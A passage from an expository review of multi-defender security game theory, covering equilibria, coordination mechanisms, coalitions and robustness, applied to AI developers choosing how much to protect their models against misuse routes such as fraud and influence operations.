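| 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 3 | 20.00 | 57 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 9 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 63 | 1.90 | 57 |

With upkeep, the price of anarchy approaches 2 and never exceeds it, but the avoidable loss is the same as without upkeep and still grows with every new defender. Upkeep adds the same amount to both totals, which brings their ratio closer to 1. The constant limit, which Lou and Vorobeychik called surprising, is therefore no reason to think that over-protection matters less in large groups.

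These totals also count only the defenders' losses. Much of the harm from AI misuse falls on other people, such as victims of fraud, and they benefit if developers compete to be the hardest to misuse, so coverage that is excessive for developers as a group may not be for society. But attackers who switch models do as much harm as before. The covert campaign that ChatGPT refused to help plan, for instance, seems to have gone ahead with other models.

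*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) added links between targets, so that a successful attack on one can spread to its neighbours, as a failure spreads through a power grid. Protecting a target then also helps the owners of nearby targets, who contribute nothing to it, and this can lead to too little protection instead of too much. The researchers simulated networks of 64 targets divided among different numbers of defenders. Dividing the network among more defenders increased over-protection when attacks rarely spread, but defenders usually protected too little when attacks spread easily. Results were worst with a moderate number of defenders and close to the best possible when every target had its own defender. In three sections of real power networks, however, over-protection was the main problem even when attacks spread fairly easily. The researchers could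 only approximate the equilibria, by letting defenders repeatedly adjust to one another from random starting points.

AI developers could over-protect or under-protect their models. Over-protection is more likely if a developer's safeguards mainly send attackers elsewhere, and under-protection is more likely if a method that defeats one model then works on others.

### Ties between targets

In their 2018 paper on uncoordinated defenders, Gan and colleagues let each defender guard any target, and different defenders could value the same target differently. Each defender has a fixed number of resources. The defenders choose their coverage simultaneously and randomize independently.

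Ties are as common in this game as with a single defender, because defenders again gain by moving coverage towards whichever target the attacker prefers. Each defender's payoff therefore depends on which tied target the attacker picks.

Since a single defender can steer that choice, theorists usually assume that the attacker picks the tied target the defender likes best. This optimistic assumption fails when two defenders want different targets attacked. Lou and colleagues give an example in which two defenders own one target each and protection costs almost nothing. If neither target is protected, they are tied, and each defender assumes that the attacker will choose the other one. Neither spends anything, although one of them is about to suffer an attack it could have diverted at that low cost. *Multi-Defender Security Games on Networks* (Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford, 2014) had already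 shown that the optimistic assumption can produce significant under-investment for this reason.

Lou and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses at random among tied targets. Gan and colleagues instead assume that each defender is pessimistic and expects the attacker to pick the tied target that is worst for that defender. A pessimistic defender may do better than it expects but never worse. It also cannot justify changing its coverage by assuming that the attacker will break a tie in its favour.

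A drawback of pessimism is that there may be no exact equilibrium, even with one defender. In the earlier example, one resource protects three equally attractive targets, where stopping an attack is worth 1, 2 or 3 and failing is worth nothing. With coverage of 1/3 on each, a pessimistic defender expects the attacker to choose the target where stopping the attack is worth 1, which gives a payoff of 1/3. If the defender lowers coverage of the most rewarding target by 0.01, the attacker goes there and the expected payoff rises to 0.97. Lowering it by 0.001 gives 0.997. A smaller reduction is always better, but with no reduction the payoff drops back to 1/3, so there is no best choice. The cause is the attacker's abrupt switch between targets, which Mutzari and colleagues later removed by making the attacker respond smoothly.

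Some games do have an exact equilibrium, but deciding whether a given game has one is NP-hard. Gan and colleagues proved this by turning a known hard puzzle into a security game. The puzzle is to decide whether, given a list of items and some groups of three, one can choose groups that together contain every item exactly once. For example, with six items and the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, the first two groups solve the puzzle. In the game, each item is a target, and each group is a defender with one resource who badly wants to avoid an attack on its own three items. The game also has one extra target, which is as attractive to the attacker when fully covered as an item with coverage 1/3.

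Because the puzzle has a solution, the defenders for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} can cover each of their items 1/3 of the time, leaving the third defender free to guard the extra target full-time. All seven targets are then tied, and no defender can gain by changing its coverage. If the groups were instead {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6}, it would take all three to include every item, so no defender could guard the extra target full-time. Given the payoffs, any defender guarding it part-time would prefer to guard it slightly less, to draw the attack there and away from its own items. That breaks the tie, and no equilibrium exists. A quick general test for whether an equilibrium exists would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

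### Filling the targets in turn

An approximate equilibrium with slack ζ is a set of choices in which no defender can gain more than ζ by changing only its own choice. Gan and colleagues proved that one exists for every positive ζ if every defender prefers every attack to fail. Their proof shows how to construct it.

The construction is simplest when each defender ranks the routes by how much it fears an attack through them, and that ranking doesn't change with coverage. Suppose A fears fraud most, then cyber operations, then influence operations, and B has the opposite ranking. The construction starts with a coverage goal, which is the same for all three routes because the attacker values them equally. A puts its team on fraud until that route reaches the goal, then moves down its ranking until it runs out of time. B then does the same, starting with influence operations and topping up any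 route A left below the goal.

A and B randomize independently, so B's team adds protection to a route only when A's team is absent. If the route is already covered with probability c and the goal is g, B must guard it with probability (g − c)/(1 − c).

| Goal | A on fraud | A on cyber operations | B on influence operations | B on cyber operations | B's total, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
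| 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.933 |
| 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.000 |
| 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.462 | 1.112 |

A goal of 0.6 leaves B with time to spare, and a goal of 0.65 requires more time than B has. Since the total time required changes continuously with the goal, some goal in between must use exactly all of both teams' time. That goal is 0.618, the same coverage that defenders with a common goal achieved by specialising. Here A and B specialised without needing to agree on it, because each began with the route it feared most.

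The attack should fall on cyber operations, the last route to reach the goal. One of the developers reduces its coverage there very slightly, which breaks the tie by making the attacker strictly prefer that route. A would prefer an attack on influence operations, but it has no coverage there to withdraw. If A withdraws coverage from fraud, it draws the attack to the route it fears most, and if it withdraws coverage from cyber operations, attacks there succeed more often. B is in the same position with the rankings reversed. Neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its coverage, and the smaller the initial reduction, the smaller that gain.

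Spreading coverage evenly fails this test. A would guard against influence operations a third of the time, and it could reduce that coverage slightly to draw the attack to the route it fears least. B could do the same with fraud.

The argument works for any number of defenders with fixed rankings. No earlier defender can have moved on past the route that fills up last, because it would have had to fill that route first. Each defender therefore guards only routes that it fears at least as much as the one the attacker will choose, so it can never move the attack to a route it prefers by withdrawing coverage. If the attacker values some targets more than others, the construction sets its goal as an attacker payoff, which requires a different coverage for each target, as with the connected tanks. Mutzari and colleagues later adapted the construction to coalitions.

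In most games, a defender's ranking depends on coverage. Defender A might fear fraud more than cyber operations when both are poorly guarded, but less when both are well guarded. As the goal rises, the rankings change only at certain levels. Gan and colleagues apply the construction to each set of rankings in turn. If the resulting level lies in the range where those rankings hold, they have found an approximate equilibrium.

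Otherwise there must be a changeover level where one set of rankings gives a result that is too low and the other a result that is too high. Each defender then allocates part of its resources by one ranking and the rest by the other, and some split gives exactly the changeover level. Both rankings are valid there, because a defender's ranking changes only where it fears two targets equally. A computer can find the result to any chosen precision in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the game.

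In the example, the only loss from the conflict between A and B is that their teams occasionally overlap. Gan and colleagues leave open how much defenders can lose through conflicting interests in general. They also note that an approximate equilibrium may not exist for every slack if some defender wants certain attacks to succeed. A developer that gains customers whenever a rival's safeguards fail might be such a defender.

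The theorem also assumes that each resource guards one target at a time. Song, Ling and Fang (2023) showed in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* that there may be no equilibrium if resources guard fixed bundles of targets. In their model, coverage diverts attacks but never stops them. Their example has four targets arranged in a square. One defender can guard either row and wants the attack to fall on one diagonal, while the other can guard either column and prefers the opposite diagonal. Whichever target the attacker chooses, one defender would rather have a neighbouring target attacked and can divert the attack there, so the attack keeps moving around the square. With two defenders, an equilibrium always exists if they may leave part of a bundle unguarded. A developer whose software screens for several kinds of misuse at once could do this by switching off some checks, but that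 might be hard to justify to outsiders.

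## 2020 and 2021: Pooling by mechanism and by coalition

When A and B act separately, they can cover each of the three misuse routes to at most 0.618. Pooling would raise that to 0.667, but they would still have to agree on which route should be attacked once all three are equally attractive. A central authority could decide for them. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) found that no authority can meet even a short list of reasonable requirements. A year later, Mutzari and colleagues let defenders form coalitions instead. They proved that the grand coalition can always be stable if the remaining members retaliate against anyone who leaves.

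### What a central authority should achieve

In the 2020 model, the defenders hand their resources to the authority and report their own payoffs. The attacker's payoffs are common knowledge. A mechanism is the rule that turns these reports into an outcome, which is a joint allocation and the target the attacker will choose. Like a single defender, the authority can steer the attacker's choice among targets that are equally good for the attacker.

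Gan and colleagues wanted a mechanism with four properties:

- Efficiency: no other outcome would make one defender better off without making another worse off.
- Utility guarantee: every defender gets at least what it would get without coordination. There may be several equilibria without coordination, so the guarantee is strong if it matches each defender's best equilibrium and weak if it matches only its worst.
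- Strategyproofness: no defender can gain by misreporting its payoffs.
- Individual rationality: no defender can gain by disobeying the authority. This matters when the authority can recommend an allocation but not enforce it.

No mechanism can meet the strong guarantee, even with only two routes. Suppose A and B have one team each, and the attacker can choose between fraud and influence operations, which it values equally. A would rather the attacker try influence operations, and B would rather it try fraud. If A guards against fraud full-time and B guards against influence operations full-time, every attack fails and the attacker is indifferent between the routes.

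Suppose the attack lands on influence operations, the best result for A. B would like to move it to fraud, but influence operations already have full coverage, so B cannot add more there, and it has no team on fraud to withdraw. Neither developer can gain by changing its coverage, so this is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the attack landing on fraud, the best result for B, is also an equilibrium. The strong guarantee would require the authority to match both results with a single attack.

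Little is at stake in this example because the attack fails wherever it lands, so a developer would probably not refuse to pool over it. The weak guarantee is a more sensible minimum, and the authority can always meet it by reproducing the coverage of some equilibrium. Combining that guarantee with the other properties is harder.

### Why developers would lie

With three or more targets, no mechanism can be strategyproof and also meet the weak guarantee. To see why in the running example, suppose each developer again has a fixed ranking of the routes. The ranking is fixed here because each developer would rather suffer a successful attack on a route it fears less than a failed attack on one it fears more. Gan and colleagues call such payoffs non-overlapping.

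A developer acting alone can always keep the attack away from the route it fears most by guarding that route full-time. The other developer's team cannot fully cover both remaining routes, so the attacker will prefer one of those. To meet the weak guarantee, the authority must therefore never allow an attack on the route that either developer reports fearing most.

Now suppose both developers fear fraud most, but A fears influence operations least and B fears cyber operations least.

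| A's reported worst fear | B's reported worst fear | Where the attack may land |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (true) | Fraud (true) | Cyber operations or influence operations |
| Cyber operations (false) | Fraud (true) | Influence operations, which A fears least |
| Fraud (true) | Influence operations (false) | Cyber operations, which B fears least |

If the authority responds to honest reports by choosing cyber operations, A can gain by claiming to fear those most. If it chooses influence operations, B can gain by a similar lie.

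For the general case, Gan and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. Under the theorem, if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets its favourite. In the security game, the targets are the candidates and the defenders' rankings are the votes. The weak guarantee ensures that every target can win, because if all defenders fear the same target least, the attack lands there in every equilibrium. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore always send the attack where one particular defender wants it. But that may be the target another defender fears most, and that defender could have avoided this outcome by acting alone.

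The proof assumes that the authority must accept whatever ranking a defender reports. If the authority could check from past losses that A fears fraud most, A's lie in the table would fail. Developers might easily document some fears, such as the cost of refunds after fraud, but an outsider would struggle to verify how much a developer fears a political scandal.

### Why developers would disobey

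Suppose the authority knows everyone's payoffs but can only make recommendations. Each day it draws a joint assignment at random and privately recommends to each defender where to send its team. The defenders know the probabilities but not one another's recommendations. Gan and colleagues proved that no mechanism of this kind can always be efficient, meet the weak guarantee and be individually rational at once.

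Their proof uses a game with three defenders, who have one team each, and five targets. A successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker on targets a, b and c, and 0.7 on d and e. A failed attack is worth nothing. The defenders have fixed rankings:

| Defender | Targets, from most to least feared |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | c, b, a, d, e |
| 3 | e, d, c, b, a |

Without coordination, the attack lands on b in every equilibrium. It cannot land on a, c or e, because each is the target that some defender least wants attacked, and that defender can guard it full-time. It cannot land on d either, because defender 3 can split its time equally between d and e, which limits the attacker's expected payoff from either to 0.35. The attacker would choose d or e only if a, b and c were each covered at least 0.65 of the time, and the other two teams, randomising independently, cannot give all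 three more than 0.618. Moving the attack from b to any other target would hurt at least one defender, so the weak guarantee requires the authority to keep it on b.

Efficiency requires level coverage that uses all three teams without overlap, which means 27/41 on each of a, b and c, and 21/41 on each of d and e. (The paper prints 24/31 and 21/31, which would require more than three teams, but its argument also works with the correct fractions.) All five targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, so a defender told to guard a target it fears less than b would do better to leave it unguarded and draw the attack there. Defenders 1 and 2 both fear d and e less than b, so only defender 3 is left to guard d and e, which together need 42/41 of a team when defender 3 has only one.

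The shortfall is only 1/41 of a team. The example rules out perfect efficiency but doesn't establish how much coverage defenders would have to give up to reach an arrangement they would all follow. Gan and colleagues left open how to find the best such arrangement. Standard methods don't apply because they assume that a player's payoff from randomizing is the average of its payoffs from the separate options. Here the attacker responds to the odds, so changing them can move the attack.

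### What an authority can still achieve

An authority can easily design an efficient and strategyproof mechanism by making one defender, such as the one that contributes the most resources, the dictator. The other defenders may then be worse off than without coordination, so they have little reason to take part.

If the authority can enforce its decisions and trusts the reports, it can be efficient and meet the weak guarantee. Gan and colleagues gave a polynomial-time mechanism for this. It first computes an equilibrium without coordination. Then, for each target t, it solves the following problem:

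- maximise over all coverages: the sum of the defenders' payoffs from an attack on t
- subject to: every defender gets at least its equilibrium payoff, the attacker likes no other target better than t, and the defenders have enough resources

The mechanism chooses the target with the highest sum. At least one of these problems always has a solution, because pooled teams can reproduce any coverage that separate teams achieve. In the running example, if A fears fraud most and B fears influence operations most, the attack in equilibrium lands on cyber operations, where coverage is 0.618. The mechanism leaves the attack there and raises coverage to 0.667, which benefits both developers. But a developer can gain more weight in the sum by exaggerating its losses.

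An authority can avoid this problem if the defenders are already in an equilibrium that everyone can see. It can then keep the attack on the same target and raise that target's coverage as far as possible. It never asks about payoffs, so nobody can gain by misreporting them. Gan and colleagues proved that this mechanism is efficient and strategyproof and meets the weak guarantee, provided that every defender has a fixed ranking and every target has some coverage but not full coverage in the existing equilibrium.

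This works because the existing coverage reveals enough about what the defenders want. In such an equilibrium, all targets are equally attractive to the attacker, so a defender could attract the attack to a target it guards by reducing its coverage there. If it keeps guarding that target, it must fear an attack there more than one on the target where the attack currently lands. Every other target has at least one such defender, who would be worse off if the authority moved the attack there. The proof assumes that the defenders reached the equilibrium honestly, but developers that expected to pool later might change their monitoring beforehand to get a better starting point.

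Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2022), in *Defense coordination in security games*, extended this work with a new equilibrium concept for defenders who act separately. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists and can be computed efficiently. They also gave mechanisms for every combination of properties that their impossibility results do not rule out.

### Coalitions and retaliation

Mutzari and colleagues studied coalitions because defenders with similar views might still cooperate, and others might cooperate under an enforceable contract. Separate coalitions still randomise their defences independently of one another.

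In their model, a group of defenders deviates by leaving and choosing the coverage it will provide. The remaining defenders form a single coalition and retaliate. The deviation succeeds only if every member of the departing group gains no matter how the others retaliate, so the remaining defenders can prevent it by denying a gain to just one member. An arrangement is in the alpha-core if no deviation from it succeeds.

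Defenders are again pessimistic about ties, so a group may gain slightly just by breaking a tie. Mutzari and colleagues therefore count a deviation only if every member of the group gains at least a slack ζ. An arrangement is in the limiting core if it is the limit of a sequence of arrangements whose slack shrinks to zero.

They proved that the limiting core always contains an arrangement with the grand coalition, so it is never empty. Their proof covers games in which the defenders can use all their resources and still have level coverage. They state that it extends to the remaining games, in which the defenders have enough resources to fully cover a target that the attacker would still like best. They expect such games to be rare.

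### Building a stable grand coalition

The algorithm adapts the 2018 construction, in which defenders fill the targets in turn and the attack lands on the last one to fill up. It is simpler here because pooled teams never overlap, so the total resources determine in advance the level coverage reached at the end. Each defender therefore needs to rank the targets only once, by how much it would want to avoid an attack on each at that coverage.

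To run the algorithm on the running example, suppose that failed attacks cost the developers nothing and successful ones cost them the following:

| Route | Loss to A | Loss to B | A's share of coverage | B's share of coverage | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Cyber operations | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Influence operations | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

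Developer A fills fraud first and spends the rest of its time on cyber operations. Developer B fills influence operations and then finishes cyber operations, the last route to reach 2/3. An attack by that route succeeds a third of the time, so each developer expects to lose 2/3.

If A leaves, B can retaliate by continuing to spend 2/3 of its time on influence operations and 1/3 on cyber operations. The two teams then draw separately, so they sometimes overlap.

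| A's time on fraud | A's time on cyber operations | Coverage of fraud | Coverage of cyber operations | Where the attack lands | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | Fraud | 1.50 |
| Just over 0.600 | Just under 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | Cyber operations | 0.80 |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.556 | Cyber operations | 0.89 |
| 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.333 | Cyber operations | 1.33 |

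If A leaves the coalition, it loses at least 0.80, compared with 0.67 if it stays. To do better by leaving, A would need to raise both fraud and cyber operations above 2/3. That would take more than 2/3 of its time on fraud and more than half on cyber operations, which is more time than it has.

The general proof works the same way for a group of any size. If a group leaves and the others keep their old shares, total coverage cannot rise, because the same resources at best avoid overlapping. If coverage stays the same, all covered targets are still tied, and a pessimistic deviator expects to do no better than before. Otherwise, coverage of some target must fall.

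The attacker then chooses a target whose coverage has fallen, because only those have become more attractive. The retaliators have kept their shares, so this target must be one that a deviator used to help cover. As in the 2018 construction, that deviator must fear this target at least as much as the last target to fill up. It now faces an attack there with less coverage than before, so it is worse off than if it had stayed. A deviation needs every member to gain, so this one fails.

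Retaliation in this proof is mild, since the others only carry on as before. They could often do more harm. For instance, B could guard influence operations full-time, leaving A to cover the other two routes alone at no more than 1/2 each. A would then lose at least 1. Those left behind might not respond in either way, since neither response need be in their own interest once the group has left.

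Every arrangement in the limiting core has the same coverage as full pooling. Mutzari and colleagues used this to prove that no other arrangement could make every defender better off. Another arrangement might still benefit one defender without making the others worse off.

### The strict core and the cost of computing

A developer that doesn't care which route the attacker chooses gains nothing by helping another developer redirect the attack, so under the definition so far, its indifference is enough to block the deviation. Mutzari and colleagues also define a strict core, where a deviation succeeds if one member gains and no other member loses. They show that any arrangement in the strict core is fully efficient, but that the strict core can be empty.

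The strict core may be the better guide for AI developers. The model excludes payments, but in practice a small favour might persuade an indifferent developer to join a breakaway group, so a coalition that relies on indifferent developers staying would not be very secure.

Finding all the stable arrangements can also be hard. Mutzari and colleagues proved that, even with only two defenders, it is NP-hard to decide whether the limiting core contains any arrangement without the grand coalition. The difficulty probably comes from the coverage requirement. Two defenders who draw separately can match pooled coverage only if they never guard the same target, so they would have to divide the targets so that each defender's coverages add up to exactly that defender's resources. Dividing a list of numbers to reach exact totals is a well-known hard problem.

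In the running example, each route needs coverage of 2/3, and no set of routes needs exactly one team in total. The grand coalition is therefore the only stable arrangement for A and B. With a fourth identical route, each would need coverage of 1/2, and the developers could match pooled coverage by taking two routes each. The problem is difficult in general, but this matters little at a small scale, since a computer could check all 128 ways to divide seven routes between two developers.

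Checking whether one given group can gain by leaving takes only polynomial time. The method first computes how much coverage each target would need for an attack there to leave every deviator better off than before. In the running example, A would need more than 7/9 on fraud, 2/3 on cyber operations and 1/3 on influence operations. A's one team can't provide that much in total, so A has to leave some targets below these levels and hope the attacker goes elsewhere.

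The retaliators can respond by covering the safe targets so well that the attacker turns to an unsafe one. The method therefore finds the group's best way to make the unsafe targets unattractive, then checks whether the retaliators have enough resources to redirect the attack. With n targets, it needs to consider only n + 1 ways of dividing them into safe and unsafe, because it can order the targets by how attractive they would be at the safe coverage.

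If nobody specifies the group, one can check every possible group. Six developers can form only 63 groups, but the number roughly doubles with each extra developer. Mutzari and colleagues found a faster method for cases where many defenders have identical payoffs, which only requires checking combinations of defender types. They knew of no efficient method for the general case.

### Why the two results are compatible

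The coalition theorem does not contradict the earlier impossibility results, because it assumes that defenders neither lie nor disobey. Mutzari and colleagues list the lack of need for a trusted third party or honest reporting as an advantage of their approach, but someone has to know every defender's payoffs to run their algorithm. The theorem would offer no protection if A could misstate its losses beforehand. A coalition also directs its members' resources. The model allows a defender to leave openly with others, but does not consider one that stays and quietly ignores its instructions.

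The weak guarantee compares cooperation with a world in which nobody coordinates, whereas the alpha-core compares it with leaving while everyone else stays together and retaliates. A defender may prefer staying to leaving even if it would have been better off had the coalition never formed.

This happens when the algorithm runs on the game with three defenders and five targets. Defender 1 fills a and as much of b as it can. Defender 2 fills c, finishes b and has 1/41 of its team left for d. Defender 3 fills e and finishes d, the last target to fill up. No defender has to guard a target that it fears less than d, so none would gain by disobeying. But the attack now lands on d, and defender 3 fears that more than an attack on b, the target that would be hit if nobody coordinated.

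Defender 3 cannot avoid the attack by leaving the grand coalition. If defenders 1 and 2 pool their teams, they can give a, b and c a coverage of 2/3 each, which leaves the attacker an expected payoff of 1/3 from each. Defender 3 alone cannot bring the attacker's payoffs from d and e both below 0.35, so the attack still lands on one of them. The grand coalition cannot protect defender 3 by moving the attack back to b either, because defenders 1 and 2 would then leave together and force it onto d or e. Every arrangement in the limiting core of this game therefore leaves defender 3 worse off than if all three had acted separately.

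## 2022: Solutions that survive small errors about the attacker

In the running example, A and B pool by covering all three routes at 2/3, with very slightly weaker coverage of cyber operations, so that the attacker chooses that route and each expects to lose 2/3. This works only if they know exactly what each route is worth to the attacker. In 2022, Mutzari and colleagues proposed a model in which small errors about the attacker have only small effects, and proved that defenders can still find approximately stable arrangements. However, their theorems guarantee much less than a worked example in the paper suggests.

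### How a small error upsets a pool

Suppose a successful influence operation is worth 1.1 to the attacker, but A and B believe it is worth 1. With coverage of 2/3, the attacker expects about 0.367 from that route and 0.333 from the others. If it always picks the best route, it will now choose influence operations every time. B's expected loss rises from 0.67 to 1, and A's falls to 0.33.

B may now want to leave. If A kept guarding the same routes, B could reduce its expected loss to about 0.83 by leaving. A could prevent this gain by guarding fraud full-time. B would then lose at least 1.05, but A would also lose about 1.05, three times what it loses in the pool. Before the error, A could deter B by guarding the same routes as usual, but now it needs a threat that it might not want to carry out.

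Much smaller errors can do the same damage. If A and B steer the attack by reducing coverage of cyber operations by 0.001, misjudging the value of influence operations by half a percent is enough to redirect it.

Other solutions that depend on exact ties are just as delicate. Song and colleagues used a square game to show that an equilibrium may not exist. The symmetric version of that game does have an equilibrium, with equal coverage everywhere, but only because a defender who tries to move the attack creates a new tie and expects the attacker to break it in the worst way. Song and colleagues had to make the coverage slightly uneven to remove this equilibrium.

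The jump disappears under quantal response, also called softmax, where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. In the table, influence operations are worth 1.1 and coverage is 2/3 everywhere. If they were worth 1, both developers would expect to lose 0.67 in every row.

| How the attacker chooses | Probability of an attack on influence operations | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
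| Always the best route | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Softmax, λ = 30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Softmax, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

An error of 10 percent still matters under softmax, but if influence operations were worth 1.001, the attacker would choose them with probability 0.336 at λ = 30, barely above 1/3.

### No shared worst case

Researchers are still developing worst-case planning for a single leader. For example, *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) considers a leader with several followers who might settle on any of several equilibria. The leader plans for the equilibrium that is worst for it.

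With two defenders, it is unclear whose worst case to use, because the payoffs that are worst for one may not be worst for the other. Suppose A and B know only that each route is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 to the attacker. With coverage of 2/3, A's worst case is that fraud is worth slightly more than the other routes, because the attacker then chooses the route A fears most. B's worst case is that influence operations are worth slightly more.

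Each developer could plan for its own worst case. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes an equilibrium of this kind, which Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed for games where everyone moves at once. In the running example, A and B would each plan to lose 1, or 2 in total, although their combined loss from an attack on any one route is only 4/3. Mutzari and colleagues object that defenders who also assume every tie breaks against them would be planning for different attackers hitting different targets, as if in "parallel universes".

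Such plans can also make cooperation look worse than it is, because a developer that judges every joint arrangement by the outcome it fears most will reject some that would benefit everyone on average. Mutzari and colleagues therefore assume that all defenders assign the same probabilities to the attacker's actions.

### An attacker who responds smoothly

They describe the attacker by an attacker behaviour function, written ω. It takes the attacker's expected payoff from every target and gives the probability of an attack on each. The function must be smooth, so that probabilities never jump, and it must satisfy three axioms:

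- The probabilities are never negative and add up to 1.
- Raising the attacker's payoff from a target raises the probability of an attack there.
- Within any group of targets, the relative odds of an attack depend only on the payoffs in that group.

Softmax satisfies all three, but the defenders don't have to assume it or any other particular formula. The probabilities can reflect several kinds of uncertainty at once. The defenders may have poor data on what the attacker wants, and the attacker may make mistakes and may know the coverage only roughly.

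The third axiom is the most questionable. Suppose the routes include romance scams, investment scams and influence operations, and developers make romance scams harder. Many romance scammers would probably switch to investment scams, which need similar skills. But the axiom requires the odds between investment scams and influence operations to stay the same, so both must gain attacks in the same proportion.

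Attackers must also choose well most of the time. An attacker behaviour function satisfies the (δ, ε) condition if:

- whenever a target's payoff is more than δ below the best available, the probability of an attack on it is below ε

Softmax meets this condition if λ is at least ln(1/ε)/δ. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, λ must be at least about 230. With λ = 5 and the same ε, δ would have to be about 0.46, because an attacker could still pick a target with probability 0.1 or more unless its payoff were well below the best. The theorems apply only when δ and ε are small, so they cover only attackers who rarely choose a target with a payoff much below the best.

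### The robustness theorem

Two games are η-near if each attacker or defender payoff differs by at most η between them, and their behaviour functions always give each target probabilities within η of each other. A solution is η-robust if it remains a solution in every game η-near to the one the defenders assumed.

The theorem starts from an arrangement with slack ζ in the assumed game. Because ω is smooth, there is a constant b such that, for any given coverage, a defender's expected payoff differs by at most bη/2 between the assumed game and the true one. For any change a defender might make:

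- its true payoff after the change is at most bη/2 above its assumed payoff after the change
- its assumed payoff after the change is at most ζ above its assumed payoff without it
- its assumed payoff without the change is at most bη/2 above its true payoff without it

Adding these up, the defender truly gains at most ζ + bη. The arrangement is therefore η-robust with slack ζ + bη.

The proof for coalitions is almost the same. If a group leaves in the assumed game, the others can respond so that at least one member of the group gains no more than ζ. In the true game, the same response limits that member's gain to ζ + bη.

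The theorem also covers developers who disagree about the attacker. Developer A might think fraud is worth 1.01 to the attacker, and developer B might think it is worth 0.99. If both beliefs are η-near to the game they used to work out their arrangement, neither developer expects to gain more than ζ + bη by changing its own coverage. Their estimates need to agree only roughly, which is more realistic than assuming they are identical.

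### Defending separately

The theorem is useful only if the defenders can find an arrangement with a small ζ. Mutzari and colleagues adapted a 2018 construction by Gan and colleagues. In the running example, the original construction gives every route a coverage of 0.618 and then lowers the coverage of cyber operations very slightly. Such a small difference doesn't work when the attacker responds smoothly, because the attacker would spread its attacks almost evenly over the three routes.

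The solution is to set a coverage goal slightly too high for the teams to reach on every route. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the goal is 0.63. A guards fraud 63 percent of the time and cyber operations the other 37 percent, and B splits its time the same way between influence operations and cyber operations. Coverage reaches 0.63 on fraud and influence operations but only 0.603 on cyber operations. The attacker's payoff is then 0.027 higher on cyber operations than on the other routes. This gap is larger than δ, so the attacker rarely chooses another route. Each developer expects to lose about 0.79, only slightly more than the 0.76 it would expect to lose if the attack fell on cyber operations with coverage of 0.618.

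To make an attack on influence operations likely, A would have to cover both fraud and cyber operations to at least 0.62. This would take 1.02 teams, but A has only one. As in the 2018 construction, A would lose by drawing the attack to fraud. A can move a little coverage from fraud to cyber operations while keeping cyber operations attractive to the attacker, but this reduces its expected loss by less than 0.03. B faces the same limits, with the roles of fraud and influence operations swapped.

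For the general case, Mutzari and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm and proved that it finds an approximate equilibrium with slack:

- ζ = k₁·δ + k₂·ε

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the payoffs and resources in the game but not on the behaviour function. The first term covers gains from small shifts in coverage, and the second covers the rare attacks on other targets.

The proof excludes saturated games, in which the defenders could cover some target almost fully and the attacker would still pick it with probability ε or more. In such a game, the defenders may be unable to make the other targets less attractive than the one they want attacked. The game with two teams and three identical routes is far from saturated, because a route with almost full coverage would be much less attractive than at least one of the others. Mutzari and colleagues expect a method like the one from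 2018 to handle saturated games.

The constants in the general proof are very large. With the payoffs in the running example, k₁ is about 1,050 and k₂ is 12, so the defenders would need δ below 0.0001 to guarantee a slack of 0.1. Calculating directly for A and B gives a much better result, with a gain below 0.03 at δ = 0.01, not counting the effect of rare attacks. Developers who know their game should therefore calculate the slack directly rather than use the general formula.

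### Pooling without pessimism

The algorithm for a pool begins the same way, but the teams no longer overlap. With δ = 0.001, A and B could cover fraud and influence operations at 0.671 and cyber operations at 0.659. The gap is again larger than δ, so the attacker almost always chooses cyber operations.

If A leaves, it cannot make an attack on influence operations likely, because it never guarded them. It can only make fraud and cyber operations about equally attractive, hoping for a mix of attacks that it prefers. In the 2021 model, B could keep its coverage unchanged, because A expected the worst outcome from a tie. Now B has to respond. It has covered influence operations slightly more than necessary, so it can move a little of that coverage to whichever of the other two routes it wants to protect. The attacker then chooses a single route that A helped to guard, and A fears every such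 route at least as much as cyber operations.

The same argument works for any group smaller than the grand coalition. One of its members must fear the target that the others leave exposed at least as much as the original target, so that member gains almost nothing. For the running example, the proof gives a maximum slack of 26·δ + 9·ε, or 0.035 if both δ and ε are 0.001. This is much better than the guarantee for separate defenders.

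All the defenders together might still prefer a different arrangement. Mutzari and colleagues illustrate this with two defenders who have one resource each. There are three targets, which the attacker values equally at 1 unguarded and 0 guarded. The defenders care only about where the attack lands, not whether it succeeds:

| Target attacked | Payoff to defender 1 | Payoff to defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
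| 1 | 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Defender 1 guards target 1 first and defender 2 guards target 2 first. Target 3 is guarded last, so the attacker chooses it and each defender gets about 2. But if they guarded target 3 a little more and made the other two equally attractive, the attacker would choose each of those two half the time, and each defender would get 150.5 on average.

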